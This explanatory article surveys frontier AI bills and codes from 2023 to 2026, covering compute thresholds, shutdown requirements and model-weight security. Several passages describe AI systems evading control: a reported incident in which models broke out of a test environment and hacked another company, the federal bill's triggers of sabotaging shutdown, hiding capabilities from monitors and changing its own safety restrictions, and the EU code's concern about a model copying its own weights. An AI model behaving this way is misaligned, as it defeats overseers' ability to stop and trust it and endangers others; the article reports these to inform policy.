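# Minimum safety measures listed in frontier AI bills and codes, 2023 to 2026

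## What a list of required safeguards is, and which texts contain one

Frontier AI regulation covers the laws, bills and codes of practice that governments address to the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. Many of these texts list minimum safety measures that a developer must take, or at least write about, because its models might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack, or might escape the developer's control. Typical measures are a way to shut a model down, protection against theft of the model, testing before release and an outside audit. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted laws in this field. China, South Korea, Japan and Singapore have issued their own lists, and members of the US Congress have proposed several, none of which has become law.

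The lists share many items but differ more in the wording around them, which determines what a developer has to do. For example, two laws can both mention security against theft, but one requires every company to have it while the other requires a company only to publish a short statement about it.

### What legislators mean by a frontier model

Nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be before training it, so legislators have relied on a stand-in, the amount of computing used to train it, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The definition that now prevails in American state law comes from *California SB 53* (2025). It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training the developer applies to an existing model. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and can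 adapt to many different tasks.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand of them running constantly at that rate would take just under four months.

Computing power has practical advantages as a legal test because a developer can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can estimate it roughly. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and to consider, among other things, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether others can verify the answer. But computing power measures what goes into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do.

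Most of the American texts add a financial test, so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may also come to pose catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. A model that meets all of a text's tests is a covered model, and its maker is a covered developer.

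### Why they list safeguards at all

The large AI companies had already written their own safety plans by the time legislators acted. California's legislature found in SB 53 that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough for the public to rely on it. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that the state can enforce. On this view, the purpose of a list is to make every company address the same safety measures.

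New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored his state's bill, gave a simpler reason in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). He compared AI safeguards to seatbelts and airbags, which no parent would let a car go without. The comparison fits a list of required safeguards because an inspector can check whether a car has a seatbelt, but it fits AI less well to the extent that engineers still disagree about which safeguards work.

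The EU needed more detail than its AI Act provides. The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from those models. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that it is unclear what this requires in practice. Companies can use a code of practice with named measures to see what regulators are likely to accept.

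The usual objection to such a list is that it becomes outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, favors starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Drafters have mostly responded by keeping safeguards on the list but wording the requirements less strictly.

### Five grades of legal force

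The resulting wordings fall into five grades. Protection of model weights is a good example because many of the texts include it. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model.

A fixed measure is a safeguard that the text names and requires of every covered developer. For example, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required every covered developer to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access before training began. Developers could have disputed how strong "reasonable" protections had to be, but a developer with none would have been in breach, whatever else it had done to keep the model safe.

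A measure with permitted equivalents is a named safeguard that a developer may replace with another achieving the same goal. The EU's code of practice uses such measures. Its signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and the code then names particular protections. A signatory may replace most of these with others that meet the same objectives, but it must explain the substitution. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the code that deals with severe risks, applies a related rule to methods in general. Signatories accept that their methods will often need to be at least state of the art, unless less advanced ones can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

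A duty of care requires a developer to act reasonably to prevent a harm but lets the developer choose how. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, contained one in the version the legislature passed in June 2025. It required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", the bill's term for mass-casualty or very costly events. The clause does not mention model weights. A company that left its weights on a poorly guarded server might well have breached the duty, but a court would have had to decide that, quite possibly after something had gone wrong.

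A framework topic is a subject that a developer's published plan must address, although the law does not specify what the plan must say about it. Weight security is a framework topic in SB 53, which requires a large developer's plan to describe how it approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". On its face, a plan with weak protections satisfies this clause. The developer must comply with whatever it publishes, however, so the strictness of the duty depends on what it chose to write, and a cautious developer has a reason to promise little.

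A recommendation is a listed safeguard that a developer can omit without legal penalty. In the White House voluntary commitments of 2023, AI companies agreed to invest in security and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights, but the document set no penalty for failing to do so. Binding laws can also contain recommendations. Under SB 53, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report serious incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

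The grades apply to single clauses, so one text can mix several of them. SB 1047 combined fixed measures with a general duty to take reasonable care. The EU code is harder to classify. It fits better among the measures with permitted equivalents than among the recommendations, even though no company has to sign it, because the AI Act's own duties bind every provider. A company that doesn't sign the code has to meet those duties through what the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls "other appropriate methods".

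A list of any grade applies the same safeguards to every developer. It differs from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer making a safety case can choose whatever safeguards the argument needs. The closest thing to a safety case in these texts is the model report under the EU code. CSET explains that the provider must justify in detail in this report why it judged a model's systemic risks acceptable.

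### The voluntary texts of 2023

The first lists had no legal force. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September. The commitments applied mainly to future models more powerful than those already on the market. The document gave examples of existing models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, but did not set a computing threshold.

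The British government published "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety" on October 27, 2023, a few days before it hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The paper set out nine areas of practice for companies to consider. It defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. On October 30, the G7 countries issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which lists eleven actions for organizations developing "the most advanced AI systems". Both documents are voluntary, and neither uses a numerical threshold to define the systems it covers.

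That same day, President Biden issued an executive order that introduced the 10^26 threshold to American policy. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already adopted the threshold and have continued to use it.

### California, New York and Illinois

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill would have covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have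 risen with inflation. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting, among other things, that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its risk.

Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53, also by Wiener, was the legislative response. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and noted that it set no particular standards for what developers disclose. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

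SB 53 has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and has a modest set of duties. A frontier developer whose group had annual revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has the full set, including the published plan. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million during the session to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Because the test is now revenue rather than training cost, a startup with few paying customers could spend several hundred million dollars of investors' money on a single model and still face only the lighter tier.

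New York made a similar change within a single act. The RAISE Act passed the state Senate on June 12, 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and its duties applied to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. It was the only state text to also cover models made by distillation, which uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled copy of a frontier model counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. This clause addressed the main weakness of a computing threshold, since distillation can reproduce much of a model's ability with a small fraction of the original computing.

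Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025. The New York State Senate's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), announced "a new floor for AI safety". *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that Hochul had recorded concerns about the bill and signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in 2026. New York calls such a follow-up law a chapter amendment. Chapter amendments are often small corrections, but this one repealed the whole of the new article and replaced it with another.

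The replacement passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026 and the Assembly in March, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The text, which the New York State Assembly (2026) printed as a companion bill, copies California's definitions nearly word for word, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It drops the distillation clause, so a distilled model now falls under the act only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. A developer distilling a model to save computing would have little reason to train it that much. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

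Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when it enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. They date Governor JB Pritzker's signature to July 6, while Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, gives July 7. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that he signed on a Monday, which favors July 6. The act (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) also uses the California thresholds. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a plan or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028.

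### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's rules consist of a binding law, the AI Act, and an accompanying code of practice. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no revenue or cost test. When the code came out, CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the EU threshold.

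The second layer is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. They produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and comments on the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) closed on March 30. The final version appeared on July 10, 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that providers could use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though signing remains voluntary.

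Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on August 1 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The European Commission's running list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 signatories to the full code, including Anthropic. It also includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed only the safety and security chapter and has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by "alternative adequate means". The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies follow the safety measures, because the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and many of the signatories are small firms with no such model.

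Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Meta must still comply with the Act.

For the first year, the Commission could not penalize anyone under these provisions. Providers already had to comply, and the Commission's AI Office used the time for technical discussions with them (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

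The table lists the thresholds and the scale of harm each text is meant to prevent. The state laws call this harm "critical harm" or "catastrophic risk".

| Text | Training computing | Money test | Scale of harm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | More than 10^26 FLOP | Training cost above $100 million | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Vetoed September 2024 |
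| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | More than 10^26 FLOP, or distilled from such a model | Computing cost above $100 million per model ($5 million if distilled) and $100 million in total | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 |
| SB 53, California | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | In force since January 1, 2026 |
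| RAISE Act, 2026 text | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; plan and audit duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | No figure | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

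## The ability to shut a model down

An AI model needs computers to run, so whoever controls the computers can stop it. A shutdown requirement is meant to make developers prepare to do this quickly. But a model is also a file of weights that anyone with access can copy, and a developer can shut down only the copies it controls. Much of the argument over shutdown clauses has been about copies outside the developer's control.

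### SB 1047's clause

The final text of SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model.

The bill left the decision to shut a model down mostly to the developer. The developer had to describe in detail, in its safety and security protocol, the conditions under which it would do so, and then follow that protocol. The bill set no conditions of its own, so a developer could have reserved shutdown for extreme cases if this was consistent with its general duty to take reasonable care. When it did shut a model down, it had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a power company that depended on the model.

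The developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping any training of a covered model, as well as every covered model and "covered model derivative" the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. The bill did not define "controlled".

Suppose a developer has trained a covered model and three copies are running. The first runs on the developer's own servers and answers questions from paying users. The developer clearly controls this copy and must be able to stop it.

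The second copy is on machines that a business customer rents from a cloud company. The developer probably controls this copy if the developer runs it for the customer or has some technical means of switching it off. The developer probably doesn't control it if the customer has received the weights and runs them itself. The bill gave no guidance on cases in between, such as a contract that only entitles the developer to demand a shutdown.

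A stranger has downloaded the third copy from the internet, where the developer published the weights. This copy is a derivative, but the developer does not control it and so would have had no duty to be able to shut it down. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defended the bill, confirms this reading for models released this way, known as open-weight models. The stranger would have had a shutdown duty only after fine-tuning the copy heavily enough to become the developer of a new covered model.

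### The dispute over open weights

The original definition was much broader. As Wiener introduced it, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Since "a person" could be anybody, the definition on its face included computers the developer did not control. But the duty would have applied to fewer developers, because the bill exempted any developer that could reasonably rule out that its model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability.

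Supporters of open-source AI objected that nobody could comply with such a clause after releasing a model's weights. A developer could publish the weights with software that checks for a stop signal, but anyone who downloaded them could remove the check. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* pointed out that developers of open models lose control by design once a third party downloads the model. It argued that lawmakers should work out how a shutdown switch could function for open models before requiring one.

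Legislators narrowed the definition in three steps. First, the June 5 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced "a person" with the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also made an exception for models available under licenses that the licensor neither negotiated separately nor granted at its discretion. Standard open-source licenses fit that description, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was hard to interpret.

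Later that month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) rewrote the definition to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. It explained that developers could build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than into the model itself, and said that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The committee also removed the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. With both changes, the duty applied to every covered developer but to fewer copies.

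The June wording was still flawed because it limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but put no such limit on "a covered model". After this amendment, Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford University, opposed the bill and argued that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found it unclear whether she had misrepresented the bill, because its text could support either reading. The final amendments in August added "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well.

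The objection was therefore correct about the February text, arguable about the June text and wrong about the bill that the legislature passed. But the amendments answered it by dropping any requirement to shut down downloaded copies. The general duty of reasonable care still applied to open models, and Brookings noted that a jury might have faulted a developer under that duty for releasing a dangerous model without restrictions.

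### The duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 also imposed a shutdown duty on companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with fast network connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100 chips, and a cluster running at it would pass 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

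According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March 2024 version imposed duties on an operator when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, assess each year whether the customer intended to deploy a covered model, and keep records for seven years. It also had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown in the event of an emergency".

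The shutdown duty stayed in the final bill and became broader. In the committee's June version, it covered any resources a customer was using to train a covered model. The final text covered resources used "to train or operate models under the customer's control" and no longer mentioned emergencies. The penalties were small for companies of this size, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones.

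This was the only part of the bill's shutdown scheme that did not depend on the developer controlling the model. It could have applied to the second copy in the example, or to a stolen copy, if the person running it rented enough computing power. But running one copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it, so most customers who only wanted to use a model would have stayed below the threshold.

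### Dependence and vagueness

Li's second objection was about people who build on other companies' models. If they fear that the programs they download will be deleted, she wrote in a passage quoted by CalChamber (2024), "they will be much more hesitant to write code and collaborate". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned Wiener in a letter that startups "may suddenly lose access" to a model if the attorney general ordered its developer to shut it down. At the time, the bill listed full shutdown among the remedies the state could seek. The final text dropped that remedy, but a court could still have granted an injunction.

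According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied that amendments had limited key requirements to models under the developer's control. This answers Li's point about downloads, since nobody would have had to disable a downloaded copy. That limit would not have helped a startup that pays for access to a model on the developer's servers. But the developer could already suspend or retire the model for its own reasons, so the bill would have added only the risk of a shutdown required by law or a court. The infrastructure clause, which was missing from the June 5 text, would have protected only the most critical users from that risk.

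Andreessen Horowitz also called the bill as a whole "troublingly vague", and the shutdown clause is an example. The bill did not define "promptly", so a developer with a model running in several data centers could not have known whether it had five minutes or a day. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* presented the lack of prescribed methods as a freedom for developers, which is a reasonable defense of leaving the method open but does not explain why the bill left out a time limit. A limit might have come from the developer's protocol, which had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check them, or from the guidance on developers' duties that a state agency had to issue by January 2027.

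### The laws that followed

The later laws in California and New York have no equivalent clause. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, or to cover shutdown in their frameworks. The closest topic a framework must cover is how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which is where it could describe its shutdown procedure.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not mention a shutdown capability either. Its duty of care might have required one for a model that was likely to act on its own, but the 2026 version dropped that duty.

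The EU code does not list a shutdown capability among its measures, but signatories promise to act if they find a model's systemic risk unacceptable, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The Commission can demand similar steps under the AI Act. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers must be able to switch the model off to withdraw it, so the code implies some shutdown capability. The code sets no time limit for a shutdown, and withdrawing a product from the market does not stop a training run.

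### The AI Kill Switch Act

Shutdown requirements returned in 2026, first in Congress and then, late in the year, in California's proposals for emergencies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). They introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9917, according to the official House record. Two weeks later, Lieu's office reported in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that he wanted it to become law before the end of the year. Congress has not passed it.

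The draft that Lieu posted would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and it has no threshold in FLOPs. Its duties would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. SB 53 also uses a $500 million figure but counts all of a company's revenue, so the federal test would be harder to meet. Systems available only for personal, academic or noncommercial use would be exempt.

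The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider, among other things, the burden on small businesses, the national security capabilities at stake, and how companies make their model weights available.

CISA would also have 90 days to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain four abilities:

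- to stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output;
- to terminate users' access;
- to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the government considers risky;
- to shut the system down.

Throttling, or slowing a system down, is not on this list, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) both describe it as a required capability. The draft only directs CISA to consider requiring it, as part of a graduated set of responses to a credible risk. The other responses include disabling a single capability, suspending the system, and shutting it down fully. They also include moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, which addresses the worry about dependence more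 practically than anything in SB 1047.

The government could order a company to act after a "covered incident". The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
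- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorization.

The harm threshold is far lower than SB 53's, and the other three triggers require no harm. But the incident must already have occurred, so evidence that a system is about to cause a disaster would not be enough for an order unless its behavior already fit one of the four descriptions.

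The Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so an order could be limited to certain accounts. As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

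Under the federal bill, a company that violated the provisions on emergency orders would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The limit for other violations would be $2 million a day. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have led to a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum would have been $10 million, half the federal bill's highest daily penalty.

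The draft is stamped July 13, before the event that made it news. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. It is doubtful whether the draft would cover such a case. All four triggers exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* placed the start of the incident in a cybersecurity testing environment. A company could argue that everything the model did was part of the test. The government could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion ends once a model gets out. Adding a sentence about systems that leave their test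 environment could settle the question.

### What the two definitions leave out

SB 1047's definition of shutdown listed what had to stop, including training. The federal draft does not define "shut down". Its other three abilities concern a system already in service, and it would apply only to companies that offer the system to others. It might therefore not require a developer to be able to stop a dangerous model that is still in training or that only the developer's own staff use. SB 1047 covered both situations. The federal draft goes further than SB 1047 by expressly giving the government power to order a shutdown and by providing for partial measures.

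The two texts also treat the copies in the example differently. Both cover the copy on the developer's servers. SB 1047 covered the copy on rented machines only if the developer controlled it, but also placed a duty on the cluster operator. The federal draft has no separate duty for cluster operators, though a cloud company that sold access to the model could be a covered company if it earned enough from doing so.

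The federal draft has a problem with downloaded copies that California had already dealt with. It requires a company to be able to stop inference of its covered technology, without limiting this to copies under the company's control. If a company earned $500 million a year from a hosted model and had also released the weights, the draft, read literally, would require it to be able to stop every copy in the world, which it can't do. CISA could correct this in its rules, since it has to consider how companies make their weights available. Lieu seems to have had closed-weight models in mind. In August he argued for the bill by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers don't release the weights.

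Neither text gives a developer a way to stop a model that someone else is running on their own machines, whether the developer released the weights, a thief took them, or a model copied them to an outside server. An order under the federal bill would bind the company that lost the weights, but the stolen copy could keep running after the company shut down its own service.

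## Protecting model weights from theft and misuse

A developer cannot shut down a stolen copy of its model, so it has to prevent the theft. Filters, monitoring and account bans mostly run on the developer's servers, so a thief who has the weights can run the model without these safeguards. The thief can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which costs far less than training the model did.

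A useful security clause has to settle four things:

- the asset, meaning what the developer must protect;
- the attacker it must be able to stop;
- the controls it must use;
- the proof that those controls work.

The cost of protecting model weights depends most on which kind of attacker the developer prepares for. Good passwords and a locked server room may stop an amateur, but a foreign intelligence service can bribe an employee or tamper with hardware before it reaches the data center. A clause that requires "security" without naming an attacker leaves that choice to the developer.

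### SB 1047

The final text of SB 1047, as archived by AGORA, required developers to prevent unauthorized access to, misuse of, and "unsafe post-training modifications" of covered models and all derivatives they controlled. The clause therefore covered more than theft of the weights. It also applied to an intruder who used the company's systems to retrain a model without copying it.

The bill also required protections to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". It defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can combine several kinds of attack, such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception. Security professionals use the term mainly for groups that work for governments, but a rich criminal group could also fit the bill's definition.

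The protections only had to be "reasonable", so developers did not have to guarantee that they could defeat such an attacker. A company that lost its weights to an intelligence service could have argued that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the theft. The bill named administrative, technical and physical protections but no particular controls, so a developer could not have used it as a checklist.

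One reason to require these protections before training begins is that developers save copies of the weights throughout a training run, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

The bill had stricter requirements for proving compliance. The developer would have had to describe in its safety and security protocol how it would meet the security duty, in enough detail for an outsider to check. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined compliance every year, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed an annual compliance statement. Because the bill didn't list controls, the auditor would have had to judge what counted as "reasonable".

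### From a standard to a topic in New York and California

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 kept much of this wording but moved it into the definition of the developer's protocol. The protocol had to describe reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access and misuse, including by sophisticated actors. Developers had to put the protocol into practice before deploying a model, rather than before training it, so a theft during training could have happened before the duty began.

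This was stricter than requiring a developer to describe its protections, because the protections in the plan had to be reasonable. SB 53 has no such standard. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties. This includes theft by employees, but SB 53 does not specify which external parties, from amateurs to governments, the developer should be able to stop.

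The protected asset is also narrower than in SB 1047. An intruder could run a model on the company's own machines without modifying or transferring the weights. A developer may cover this kind of misuse in its framework, but the security topic does not clearly require it to.

Like SB 53, the 2026 version of the RAISE Act requires developers to address weight security in their published frameworks. Both laws require developers to follow those frameworks, and separate rules cover the reporting of a theft. Publication should let outsiders compare companies' security, but SB 53 allows developers to redact details to protect cybersecurity. This is sensible, since a full description would help attackers, but the public may learn less about security than about other parts of the framework.

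### The EU code's security goal

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns this duty into a commitment, a security goal and 25 objectives that each have a named control.

The commitment applies throughout a model's life, until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. It covers unauthorized release and access as well as theft. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption will cover more models as downloadable ones improve.

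Each signatory must write a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the signatory must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

The code defines a non-state external threat as an operation roughly comparable to one run by ten experienced cybersecurity professionals over several months with a budget of up to €1 million. The team starts with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target.

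Under the code, insider threats include disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who get jobs at the company, and accidental leaks. They also include AI models, so a signatory has to guard against its own model copying its weights to an outside server.

### The list of controls

The code's appendix divides the controls into five groups.

| Group | Objectives | Main controls named |
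|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, email filtering, rules for removable media, regular software updates |
| Stored weights and weights in use | 6 | A register of every device that holds weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, confidential computing, restricted entry to data centers |
| Interfaces with access to weights | 4 | Access only for the people and software that need it, security reviews of interfaces, limits on output, few people with less protected access |
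| Insider threats | 4 | Background checks, staff training, isolation of models from other systems, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | 7 | Outside security reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, integrity tests of staff, intrusion detection, a response team |

Encryption protects stored weights, because a thief who steals the disk can't read them without the key. The code calls for at least 256-bit security, with the keys kept in a dedicated security chip. But the weights must be decrypted for the model to run, so the code also lists confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the rest of the machine while the processor is using it.

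Limits on how fast data can leave a system slow down anyone who gets past the other protections. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and an interface releases at most one megabyte a second, copying the weights through it takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice.

A signatory may depart from any named control, for example because of how its digital infrastructure works, but it must then "implement alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". One objective is to prevent unauthorized copying of weights to unmanaged devices, and the named control is access management with alerts. A signatory could instead keep the weights on machines that cannot send data to such devices.

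Some of the controls are flexible even without a substitution. Signatories need to use confidential computing only "as appropriate", and they may phase in the required protections as a model becomes more capable. The objective behind outside security reviews applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company with a strong security team could therefore argue that it doesn't need an outside review.

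The main evidence of a signatory's security is the model report it sends to the Commission's AI Office. The report must state the signatory's security goal, describe its protections and explain how they meet the goal. It must also justify each substitution and include any available reports from outside security reviews. The regulator gets far more information than SB 53 gives the public, but the company still makes most of the case that its security is adequate.

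### How the RAND level came and went

Two of the code's drafts included an overall security level, but the final code does not. The level came from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking organizations, and SL5 should stop their top-priority operations.

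The first draft of the code, from November 2024, set no required security level for model weights. Signatories would have described in their frameworks how they would protect weights in proportion to the risk, so weight security was close to being just a topic for those frameworks to cover. The draft listed broad types of protection and asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required signatories to protect unreleased weights against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats", in line with SL3. The drafters said that people had asked for more concrete measures and that they expected feedback on the level they had chosen.

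This draft also contained most of the controls in the final list, but it did not give signatories a general right to replace them. It proposed numerical targets, including that 100 percent of the copies of unreleased weights should have the required protections. It encouraged, but did not require, signatories that expected attacks by states to implement and research protections at SL4 or above.

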